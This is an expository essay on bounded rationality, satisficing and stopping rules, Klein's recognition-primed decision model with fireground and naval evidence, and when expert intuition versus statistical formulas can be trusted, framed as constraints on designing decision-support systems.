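# Bounded rationality and naturalistic decision-making as design constraints for decision-support systems

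## What it means to decide with limited time, knowledge and attention

Bounded rationality is choice by a decision-maker who has limited time, information, memory and computing power. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, developed the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to the prevailing economic theory, in which people weigh every option and choose the best. Naturalistic decision-making, a younger field, is the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Both matter to designers of software that advises people or acts for them, because such software usually leaves some decisions to a person with limited time and attention.

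An airliner's collision-avoidance system may detect another aircraft on a converging path, compute an escape, and use a recorded voice to tell the pilot to climb or descend. Pilots train to start the manoeuvre within about five seconds. Nobody can work out the geometry of the encounter and compare the possible climbs, descents and turns in that time. Engineers made the comparison earlier, when they wrote the system's logic, and the pilot can look for an obvious reason to refuse the instruction and otherwise follow it.

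Used this way, the equipment is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or advises the person who makes the decision. An autonomous system acts by itself and may return control to a person. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the same escape manoeuvre while the pilot monitors it and is ready to take over. A car that steers itself until the lane markings end is autonomous in this sense, and so is a software agent that edits files for an hour and then asks permission to delete a database.

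Advice takes time to read and judge. A takeover, in which a person resumes control after a system has been acting, tends to take longer, because the person may have been attending to something else and must first work out what is going on (situation assessment). In both cases the person has a time budget, the interval between the request and the moment when it is too late to act. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the design choices in systems that combine people and AI, treats time sensitivity as a condition that affects everything from the interface to how much explanation is feasible.

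### The classical model and Simon's objection

The classical way to decide is to list all the options, choose and weight the criteria, score every option on each criterion, and take the option with the highest weighted total. When outcomes are uncertain, the total becomes an expected value, found by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A person choosing among ten options on six criteria needs sixty scores and six weights. At two seconds each, these take more than two minutes to produce, before any arithmetic.

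Simon objected to the classical model of rational choice mainly because it requires so much knowledge and computation, and less because people are slow. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), his Nobel lecture in economics, lists the requirements. The chooser must know all the alternatives, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how much those consequences will matter now and later, and have one consistent measure for comparing them, however different they are. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) had already stated that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity.

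Simon's work on this question began with a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together and quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal returns on the two. They could not, because the relation between spending and results was not measurable and the two managers disagreed about what a playground was. The public works administrator saw it as a green oasis in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. More time would not have given them the common scale they needed to compare the two uses of the money.

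Simon's replacement begins with search, because most real choices don't come with a list of options. The searcher has a standard, called an aspiration level, and takes the first option that meets it. Simon named this satisficing. Where several things matter at once, the searcher can set a minimum for each and accept an option that meets them all. This requires neither weights nor a common scale, so a satisficer avoids the Milwaukee problem.

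Stopping at the first satisfactory option can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In two actual positions, he looked only for a move leading to a clearly won position and stopped when he found one. He needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

Aspiration levels also rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not, so a searcher who finds nothing acceptable will eventually either settle for less or widen the search. In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon argued that the environments in which organisms choose often have a structure that lets very simple rules work well enough. The introduction to Competition Policy International's reprint of the 1955 paper traces the phrase "bounded rationality" to *Models of Man*, his 1957 collection.

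A person who would accept $15,000 for a house would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, so a rule that calls both offers "satisfactory" ignores the seller's preference between them. Simon had more than one answer to this objection. The most useful is that the seller may never get to compare the two offers, because the seller must accept or refuse each one before the next arrives. The seller then has to decide when to stop waiting for a better offer.

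### When to stop looking

Suppose the values of the options run evenly from 0 to 1, the searcher meets them one at a time, and each inspection costs an amount c in the same units. The chapter *Applications. Markov Models*, from a mathematics text on stopping rules, solves this problem exactly. A searcher who turns down an option and goes on faces the same situation as at the start, since the money already spent is gone either way. So one fixed standard, a, is right throughout, and it is the standard at which one more inspection earns exactly what it costs. The expected gain from one more inspection, over and above a, is (1 − a)²/2. Setting that equal to c gives

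a = 1 − √(2c), for c up to 0.5.

With c = 0.02, the standard is 0.8. Each option has a one-in-five chance of meeting it, so the search takes five inspections on average. The accepted option is worth 0.9 on average, and subtracting 0.02 for each inspection leaves 0.8. With c = 0.08, the standard drops to 0.6, the search takes 2.5 inspections on average, and the average net value is 0.6. The average net value always equals the standard, because the standard is the expected value of continuing to search.

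| | c = 0.02 | c = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Inspections, on average | 5 | 2.5 |
| Value of the accepted option, on average | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Payoff after costs | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Payoff from using the other column's standard | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Payoff from inspecting ten options and taking the best | 0.71 | 0.11 |

If c represents the value of time, time pressure raises it. Quadrupling c halves the number of inspections and makes a lower standard the right policy, though it may look careless from outside. Keeping the calm-day standard under pressure reduces the payoff by 0.1, twice the loss from using the lower standard on a calm day. The last row matters most for design. It shows that a full comparison of ten options is tolerable when there is ample time but nearly worthless under pressure, so software that requires one will do worst in the emergencies it was bought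 for. Software that makes each option quicker to judge does better, because cutting c from 0.08 to 0.02 raises the same person's payoff by a third.

Many emergencies have a deadline but no steady penalty for waiting. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) analyses a seller who must sell by a fixed date while offers arrive at random moments, and derives the best policy from a simple differential equation. Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, looking is free, and a seller who misses the date gets nothing. The lowest offer worth accepting is then n/(n + 2), where n is the number of offers the seller can still expect. This threshold is 0.8 with eight offers to come, 0.6 with three and a third with one, and at the deadline any offer is worth accepting. Because the threshold falls over time, a seller can be right to accept an offer late that they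 would have been right to refuse earlier.

The deadline also changes the value of being able to return to refused options. With a steady search cost and no deadline, *Applications. Markov Models* shows that this ability is worth nothing, because the searcher's standard never falls and a searcher following the best rule never goes back. It is worth a good deal when there is a deadline and inspection is free, since the searcher could wait until the deadline and take the best option seen.

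All of this assumes that the searcher knows how the values are distributed. Simon worked out a version of the house-selling rule in an appendix and then remarked that the seller would need virtually complete information about future offers to use it. On Simon's account, a real seller starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in, and adjusts the price up or down until an offer meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

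*Bounding rationality to the world* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003) describes an experiment by Seale and Rapoport in which 25 people searched through sequences of 80 values, seeing only how each ranked against those before it. A cut-off rule best described the behaviour of 21 of them: let a certain number of values go by, then take the next one that beats everything so far. The rule matched between 41% and 74% of their decisions, a decent fit that still leaves much unexplained. In simulations by Todd and Miller, using only a dozen candidates to set the standard gave a better than 80% chance of choosing one from the top tenth of the pool. The rule fails when options get worse with time, as they do in a spreading fire, because nothing later beats the early ones.

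### The cost of thinking

Some psychologists have since put the optimum back. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information, and define the best one for a given mind in a given situation as the rule h that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)].

The first term is the expected value of the decision the rule leads the person to make. The second is the expected cost of using the rule, which depends on the time t it takes, the mental resources ρ it ties up, and the value λ, per unit of time, of what else the person could have done with those resources. The stopping problem above is a simple case in which each inspection costs c.

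In 1961 the economist George Stigler proposed that a buyer searches until the cost of visiting another dealer equals the expected benefit. Simon objected in his Nobel lecture that this requires people to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation already too complicated for them. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people need not solve this problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and long practice have mostly solved it and left them with a simple rule to apply. On Simon's view, a person's standard is whatever experience has taught so far, which may not be a good one, whereas the working hypothesis of the resource-rational view is that the standard comes close to the best available, given the time and effort that thinking takes.

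The two views are closer than their language suggests. Simon allowed that an aspiration level that keeps adapting might in the long run be equivalent to the optimum, search costs included, and Lieder and Griffiths concede that nobody should expect human heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. They present their approach as a method for generating models. When a model fails to predict what people do, the researcher revises the assumed costs and tries again. This is productive, but it makes the general idea hard to refute, because a researcher who can choose the costs freely could make many behaviours come out as optimal.

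For a designer, the difference becomes apparent when the tools change. A new display can immediately change how much time and effort an inspection takes, while a standard that took years to form will adjust more slowly. People also sometimes deliberate too long. In simple perceptual tasks that paid participants by the point and let them set their own pace, Holmes and Cohen found that people gathered more evidence before deciding than would have maximised their reward. Lieder and Griffiths contrast this result with the common criticism that people think too little.

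### Error or fit

That charge comes largely from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists who from the early 1970s compared human judgement with the rules of probability, logic and expected utility. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the half-century of work that followed as a record of shortfalls from an ideal observer, whose performance marks the upper limit. The shortfalls are systematic. For example, people tend to neglect how rare a disease is when judging what a positive test means, and they tend to be surer of their answers than their accuracy warrants. Their choices depart from expected utility even when the experimenter tells them the probabilities.

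Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, interprets the same human limits differently. Todd and Gigerenzer draw on Simon's comparison of rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, whose blades are the structure of the task and the capacities of the person. A study that compares the mind with the laws of probability examines only the person's capacities, and its standard comes from the optimising theories that Simon set out to replace. When Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting drew their questions at random from a real environment instead of selecting them, overconfidence disappeared. A later review of more than a hundred studies supported this result.

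Gigerenzer and his colleagues also argue that ignoring information may reduce accuracy only slightly. For example, a person who has heard of only one of two German cities can guess that it is the larger. Using recognition rates from American students, Goldstein and Gigerenzer calculated that this rule alone could be right in 65% of pairs of large German cities. Adding nine further facts about each recognised city, and a regression to combine them, raised the figure by only about seven percentage points. The same rule, applied to shares, beat professional fund managers in a trial in 1996–97, but a single trial in one market period is weak evidence.

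Much of the disagreement depends on which problems researchers choose. People make errors on questions selected because they are likely to mislead, and show a good deal of competence on questions sampled from ordinary life. For decision support, this somewhat weakens Gigerenzer's position, because advice is most valuable in cases such as a rare engine failure or an unusual patient, which are by definition a poor sample of the conditions in which rules of thumb developed. It also weakens the opposing position if a designer concludes that users' judgement needs correcting everywhere. Turchi and colleagues observe that such assumptions shape systems whether or not anyone states them. Designers who take formal rationality as the norm tend to build software that recommends the optimal choice or flags departures from it, while those who start from how people actually decide tend to build software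 that supports the person's own judgement.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or miss what it omits, without adequate checking. A satisficer will behave in much the same way for good reasons, because accepting a suggestion that is usually good enough ends the search at once, while checking it takes time. Whether a particular case counts as bias depends on whether there was time to check and whether checking would have been worth that time.

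### A third tradition

Much of the evidence on both sides of that dispute came from volunteers answering set questions. Naturalistic decision-making dates from a 1989 conference in Dayton, Ohio, where researchers met to discuss people who make decisions as part of their job. Gary Klein, Judith Orasanu, Roberta Calderwood and Caroline Zsambok edited the resulting book, *Decision Making in Action*, in 1993. The researchers left the laboratory because it cannot easily reproduce high stakes, long experience, or the pressures of a team and an organisation. They relied on cognitive task analysis, which uses structured interviews and observation to identify the cues, judgements and difficulties in expert work.

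Simon had worked in much the same way in Milwaukee and in large companies, and he acknowledged in his Nobel lecture that such studies are slow and expensive, that their methods are primitive, and that access is hard to get. They also lack controls, so a field account of how a commander chose is better for suggesting a hypothesis than for proving one.

Simon's satisficing house-seller inspects options until one is acceptable, but field researchers reported that experienced people under pressure often seem to hardly search at all. A familiar pattern suggests an action, which they check mentally and then carry out. Klein and colleagues named this the recognition-primed decision. It deserves trust only in some kinds of work, chiefly those with regular cues and good feedback. When people decide this way, they spend most of their effort assessing the situation, so a system that lays out and scores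 alternatives helps with a step that its most experienced users largely skip.

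## How experienced people recognise a situation and act

When Gary Klein and his colleagues began interviewing fire commanders in 1985, they expected commanders under pressure to compare perhaps two options instead of many. The commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared options at all. The recognition-primed decision model, which is based on their accounts, has to explain how a person can find a workable action without listing alternatives and judge it without comparing it to another.

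### From cues to action

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a commander who arrives at a fire and notices cues such as the colour of the smoke, the building materials and the wind. The cues match a familiar pattern, or prototype. A prototype is usually a blend of many similar fires, because officers who have attended hundreds of house fires no longer remember them separately. Only three of the 156 decisions in the study relied on a single remembered case. In one of these, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

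Klein (1993) says in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that a person who recognises a situation knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people typically do. Because the typical action comes to mind as they recognise the situation, experienced people nearly always have an action ready, even when there is no time to think further.

The expectations also let people check whether they have recognised the situation correctly. One officer led a crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and sprayed water on it. The water had less effect than expected, and the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. The officer had no idea what was going on but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues' explanation is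 that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do in a house fire.

Before acting, the person may imagine the action to check whether it will work. In one case, the leader of a rescue squad found an unconscious driver in a crashed car with jammed doors. The standard procedure was to force the metal apart with a hydraulic tool, and other firefighters were shouting for it. The leader noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports, so the crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He pictured the lift at least twice, including the angle and the support for the driver's back, found no problems, and gave the order.

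If the mental run-through exposes a flaw, the person tries to repair the plan, and if that fails, turns to the next most typical action. Another commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a road sign below a highway overpass. The standard harness fastens from the front, so he imagined turning her over, but he saw that this would endanger her and the crew and rejected it. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These fasten from behind with a single buckle, so he sent for one, less than a minute after he had started considering his options.

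The commander considered four options without comparing them with each other. The rescue also shows that this method can miss a better option. Ladder belts fit sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped through hers and fell into the arms of a ladder crew below. The commander realised only afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been better. This option had not come to mind because firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools.

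Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes three variants of the process. In the simplest, which is probably also the most common, the situation is familiar and the person carries out the typical action at once. If the situation is unclear, or an expectation fails, the person must diagnose it before acting, either by comparing its features with those of known situations (feature matching) or by constructing a story that explains the evidence (story building). If the situation is clear but the action is risky or complicated, the person simulates the action before starting. A single incident can involve both diagnosis and simulation.

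### The harassing F-4s

Klein illustrates the model with an incident from 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war. A US Navy cruiser equipped with AEGIS, a system that combines radar with missile control, was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf. Two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle near the end of their runway, coming closer to the ships with each orbit. The pilots switched on their search radars, and then the leading aircraft locked its fire-control radar onto one of the ships, a step that normally comes just before a missile launch. The rules would have allowed the cruiser's commander to shoot, but his mission was to reduce hostilities.

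The cues were familiar but the pattern was not clear, so the commander had to diagnose the situation. He tried to build a plausible story in which the pilots meant to attack, but could not. They were flying in full view and giving away their position with their radars, which they left on even while circling away from the cruiser. He also knew that the Iranians had trouble maintaining these radars and used them as little as possible. A story in which the pilots wanted to harass the ships explained all of this behaviour.

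Once he had settled on harassment, the rest followed quickly. The goals were to avoid provoking the pilots and to keep the ships safe. The cues to watch were the fighters' range, altitude, speed and use of radar. He expected them to lose interest eventually. He took the typical actions of sending radio warnings and breaking the radar lock. In case he was wrong, he told the crew to look for the sudden turn that an F-4 makes after releasing a missile, and set a minimum range at which he would fire. A crew member considered releasing chaff, a cloud of material that draws missiles away from their target. He imagined doing this and saw that the cruiser lay between the fighters and the flagship, so a missile diverted from the cruiser might hit the flagship, and he rejected the idea. The fighters eventually flew off.

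A decision analyst could have presented the same incident as a table.

| | The pilots mean to attack | The pilots mean to harass |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Threat removed | Needless killing, wider conflict |
| Hold fire | Ship or flagship hit | No harm |

To use it, the commander would have needed a value for each of the four outcomes and a probability, p, that the pilots meant to attack. Suppose that the two correct decisions cost nothing, that holding fire against a real attack costs a, and that shooting at pilots who were only harassing costs b. Firing then has the lower expected cost when

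p > b/(a + b).

If a is 100 and b is 20, the commander should fire when the chance of attack is above one in six. If b is 50, the threshold rises to one in three. A commander who put the chance at one in four would fire if b were 20 but hold fire if b were 50, and would have had to choose between those values as the fighters closed in.

The table also treats p as an input, although judging p was the hardest part, and everything the commander noticed about the radars and the flight path helped him do it. The table has no rows for the things he did, which were warning the pilots, breaking the lock and preparing to fire later. An analyst could add these rows, but would then have to value more outcomes for each one. Klein goes slightly too far in calling the analysis irrelevant to what the commander was trying to do, because the minimum range that the commander set involved the same trade-off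 between the two mistakes.

The good outcome does not prove that the method is safe. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe two cases in which commanders misjudged an approaching aircraft. The commander of the USS *Stark* judged an aircraft harmless, and it attacked the ship. The commander of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a threat and shot it down.

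### What the fire officers reported

In the fireground study, interviewers spoke for about two hours each with 26 officers, who had at least 12 years of experience and an average of 23. The officers described 32 incidents, choosing mainly difficult or unusual ones. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went back through it along a timeline, asking at each decision what the officer had known and what else could have been done. One fire, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain and was so large that Klein and colleagues counted it as three incidents, each covering roughly one day.

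| How the officer arrived at the action | Pumping station | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar pattern or case | 10 | 117 | 127 (81%) |
| Deliberated between options | 8 | 10 | 18 (12%) |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 (7%) |
| All decisions | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Officers estimated that they made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute. Speed alone does not explain why comparison was rare, since five of the ten deliberated decisions outside the pumping station also took less than a minute. When officers did compare options, they considered one or two factors, such as time and risk, and never came close to fully scoring each option.

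The pumping station fire was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. Several departments had to coordinate, no one was clearly in command at first, and outside consultants came in. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, a 2025 article from ShadowBox Training, a company that trains people in these skills, leaves this fire out and reports 117 recognition decisions out of 134, or 87%. In the original counts, the fire accounts for only 12 of the 29 exceptions and the remaining incidents for the other 17, contrary to the article's claim that most of the exceptions came from the fire.

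Later studies reported similar patterns. *Strategies of Decision Making* (Klein, 1989) summarises work with more than 150 experienced decision-makers and 450 decisions. Experienced people used recognition for 50% to 80% of decisions in nonroutine incidents, and for more than 90% when routine decisions were included. For novices the rate could fall to 40%. When they deliberated, experienced people spent more of their effort than novices on understanding the situation and less on choosing a response.

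Klein also watched an Army planning staff make 27 decisions during a five-hour exercise. Only one showed any sign that the staff had compared options side by side. Klein had expected more comparison in a team, because its members must explain themselves to one another.

### The naval figures

For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced AEGIS personnel about 14 incidents and identified 183 decisions, 103 of which were assessments of the situation. When choosing what to do, the crews generated 95% of their options by recognition and compared several options in only 5% of decisions. If the other 80 decisions were all choices of action, the crews compared options in four of them.

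*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), a later paper on a Navy display, gives slightly different percentages, which it credits to 1993 work by the same three researchers. For assessment, 87% of what the paper calls information transactions involved feature matching and 12% involved story building. These figures are consistent with the original account, in which crews used one or the other for every assessment, and they add how often each occurred.

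For action, the later paper gives 94% and 6%. With 80 decisions, the original split would be 76 and 4 and the later one 75 and 5, so reclassifying one decision could explain the change. The descriptions differ more than the numbers, because Morrison and colleagues describe the 6% as cases in which officers developed a general strategy from previous experience, which is not the same as comparing options. Both sets of percentages apparently come from the same interviews, so they should not count as two independent findings.

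In that 94%, officers recognised which tactics applied under the rules of engagement. A warship has written doctrine for many situations, and much of the skill is in seeing which part of it fits. On the fireground, by contrast, Klein and colleagues looked for decisions that a complete novice could have made safely by following a rule, and found none. "Recognition" therefore covers both well-learned doctrine and judgement built up over decades, and a designer can supply the doctrine much more easily than the judgement.

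### How good is the first option?

If people usually act on the first option that comes to mind, the quality of that option matters a great deal. Klein, Wolf, Militello and Zsambok studied it in 16 chess players, who thought aloud while looking for a good move in four difficult positions. They recorded the first move each player mentioned, even if the player finally chose a different one. The positions came from games in which panels of grandmasters had awarded points to the moves they considered playable.

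The grandmasters had given points to 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%). Of the 64 first moves that the players mentioned, 41 had points (64%). If the players had picked legal moves at random, about ten would have had points. Klein takes this as confirmation that experienced people can generate a good option first. It is the strongest evidence for this part of the model, because outside experts set the standard and the result did not depend on anyone's memory. However, random choice is an easy baseline to beat, and more than a third of the first moves earned no points. A player who always acted on the first idea would often play badly, so the step of checking the action is necessary.

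### Weak points in the evidence

Most of the evidence is people's accounts of their own thinking, which they may remember as simpler than it was. Of the 32 fireground incidents, 13 had happened more than a year before the interview, including four that had happened more than five years before. An officer who briefly weighed two options and then acted might remember only the action.

The researchers knew this, and treated introspection as a source of hypotheses rather than direct access to mental processes. They also looked first for rules, calculation and deliberation in each decision, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none, so any bias in their questions should have favoured comparison. Comparing options was also rare in studies that rely less on memory. Klein cites Mosier's study of videotapes of flight crews handling emergencies in a simulator, and simulated exercises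 with British Army officers and US Navy technicians.

Deciding what to count is a harder problem. The fire officers seldom felt that they were deciding anything, so the researchers defined a decision point as a moment when someone could have acted differently. When an officer could think of no alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested the options themselves. ShadowBox Training defends this definition because it identifies the moments when experience makes a difference. But the denominator then includes moments when the officer had only one option in mind and so had nothing to compare. In their discussion, Klein and colleagues say that officers identified more than one option at 28 of the 156 decision points and compared options at 16 of those 28 (two fewer than in their table). So when officers had alternatives in mind, they compared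 them more than half the time. This recount supports only the finding that experienced officers seldom have alternatives in mind.

It is also hard to tell from an interview whether an officer compared options or considered them one after another. The researchers did not measure how often two coders would independently classify a decision the same way, because coding one incident took three to seven hours. Instead, other members of the team read and questioned each analysis, which would catch careless mistakes but not a shared tendency to interpret decisions as recognition.

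The studies provide the least evidence on whether the decisions were good. Klein reports a review of about 450 decision points in firefighting, aviation and intensive care, in which people admitted to 25 wrong choices, 21 of which could be explained by a lack of experience. These are only the errors that people noticed and were willing to report. Michael Doherty, a critic Klein cites, asked whether research that describes decisions without evaluating them could ever explain bad ones. Researchers in the field usually answer that the best action in a real emergency often can't be identified, even in hindsight, so they use the practice of experienced people as the standard. This is reasonable for training novices, but it can't show that the experienced people are right. In chess, where an outside standard exists, experienced players were right on the first try about two-thirds of the time.

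### When experts do compare options

Klein's 1989 article and both later reports list conditions that favour recognition and conditions that favour comparing options. Time pressure, long experience, changing conditions and unclear goals favour recognition. People tend to compare options when they must justify the choice to others, when the people involved want different things, when they need the best option rather than a workable one, or when the problem requires heavy computation. The 1989 article also lists abstract data as a condition that favours comparison, because concrete experience is of little help with it.

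Cases from Klein's reports fit these conditions fairly well. Engineers deciding how to apply a new technology listed all the options for displays and input devices and narrowed them down to a few for testing. The Denver police used a formal comparison to choose a type of bullet to satisfy both officers and citizens. The problem was stable, nobody was in a hurry and the two groups had different concerns. Klein thinks it would probably be a mistake to choose a nuclear waste site by taking the first acceptable one, and equally a mistake to compare options feature by feature when an engine fails as an aircraft accelerates for take-off.

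Formal comparison also requires clear goals, good data, and criteria and weights settled beforehand. When these are missing, people who need to choose among several options use quicker methods. For example, a pilot who must divert because of bad weather may compare two airports, keep the better one, and compare it with the next, never considering more than two at once.

The conditions can conflict, and Klein does not say how to weigh them. For example, a doctor with one minute to act may later have to justify the choice to an inquiry. Klein describes the list as speculation, and it is more a summary of cases than a tested theory. It is also least helpful for novices in emergencies. Klein recommends comparison for novices because they lack the patterns that recognition requires, but he adds that they are likely to make mistakes in a formal comparison and that there is seldom time for one in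 the field.

### Where the difficulty lies

Of the 183 naval decisions, 56% were assessments of the situation. Assessment probably accounted for an even larger share of the difficulty, since many of the actions were obvious once the crew knew what it was facing. Hutchins and colleagues explain why assessment is so hard. Crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly in between. A low-flying aircraft may slow down to aim better or for some innocent reason. About a dozen such variables bear on an aircraft's identity and intent, and two or three are rarely enough to determine them. A crew may also have to follow several aircraft at once.

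Crews also make mistakes in assessing the situation. In simulator tests with existing Navy equipment, Morrison and colleagues found that officers confused one aircraft's track number with another's, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and sometimes kept their first judgement of a threat despite new information. A ranked list of responses would correct none of these errors. Software addresses the harder part of the job when it helps people see what is happening and notice when events no longer fit their first explanation. The Navy later built a display on this principle.

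People still need some support in choosing an action. Many of the actions in the naval incidents were preparations or ways of managing scarce resources, and did not end the incident. Some missiles, for example, run on batteries that last only a short time after activation, so a commander who readies them too early may not have them when they are needed. People who choose an action from experience also tend to know its weaknesses and the early signs that it is failing. Klein points out that this knowledge is likely to be missing when software suggests the action, and proposes that the software supply it with the recommendation. A bare instruction to release chaff would have made sense for the cruiser's own defence, but the crew would still have needed to notice that the flagship was behind them.

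## When fast judgement can be trusted

The recognition-primed decision model explains how experienced people find an action quickly, but not when that action is likely to be right. Gary Klein took up that question with Daniel Kahneman, a leading critic of intuitive judgement. They expected to disagree but, after several years of discussion, found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they conclude that whether to trust a professional's intuition depends on the kind of work and the chance to learn it, and that the professional's confidence is a poor guide.

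### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. For intuition to be reliable, the environment must have valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with prompt and unambiguous feedback, to learn those relationships.

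People can learn cues they cannot name. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used cognitive task analysis to identify the cues the nurses relied on. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

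An environment can have valid cues and still be uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they get better at spotting favourable bets. Share traders get prompt feedback every day but can learn almost nothing from it, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

Philip Tetlock spent many years studying long-range political forecasts and found that highly educated, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. This goes further than the evidence, which shows that the experts' experience did not help them but can't show that no method would. The narrower finding is enough for deciding whether to rely on such an expert's hunch.

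| Work | Regular cues? | Practice with prompt feedback? | Trust a fast judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander at a house fire | Yes | Yes, over many fires | Yes |
| Neonatal nurse watching for infection | Yes | Yes, over many infants | Yes |
| Commander in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding | Probably | No, such fires are too rare | With caution |
| Trader picking shares | Almost none | Feedback is prompt but teaches little | No |
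| Long-range political forecaster | Almost none | No, results take years | No |

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by touching their tongues. Many did fall ill, because he went from patient to patient without washing his hands. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked".

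Kahneman and Klein count warfare among the environments with valid cues. But few naval officers ever face a real attack, so an officer on a cruiser may have regular cues to work with but too little practice to learn them, unless simulators provide it. Nobody has said how regular the cues must be or how many cases people need to practise on, so designers may have to find out by comparing judgements with outcomes.

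### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed and assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Confidence often depends much more on how well the available information fits together than on how good it is. Several weak reports that agree can therefore make a person surer than one strong report, even if the weak reports all come from the same source. A display that shows one sensor's reading in three places could have the same effect. People also can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from long experience or from a rule of thumb that doesn't fit the case.

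Someone can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A review by James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people perform well and others in which they perform poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A professional who gets plenty of good feedback on short-term questions may carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones.

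In Klein's experience, some professionals know their limits. Weather forecasters and structural engineers typically refuse to give opinions outside their specialities, perhaps because their errors have clear and direct consequences. Even so, software that offers help only when the user feels unsure tends to miss the people who need help most.

### What formulas do better

Researchers have compared predictions from many of the professions that fail these tests with predictions from formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two methods of making a prediction from data about a person, such as test results, life history and interview ratings. In the clinical method, someone thinks the data over, sometimes with colleagues, and makes a prediction. In the mechanical method,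 a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, for outcomes that included academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas did clearly better in 63 studies and clinicians in only 8, but the other 65, about half the total, showed no real difference. The formulas' advantage was among the largest for predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

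Much of the advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients, whom others had diagnosed independently, was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements to estimate how much weight that clinician gave each of the 11 test scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they were fitted to.

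This is possible because a person's judgement is partly a rule and partly random variation. If the variation has nothing to do with the outcome, then

r(judgement, outcome) = r(rule, outcome) × r(judgement, rule),

where r is the correlation between two quantities. Suppose a clinician's rule correlates 0.5 with the true outcome, and the clinician's actual judgements correlate 0.8 with the rule. The judgements then correlate only 0.4 with the outcome. An equation that copies the rule gets back to 0.5 without knowing anything that the clinician doesn't.

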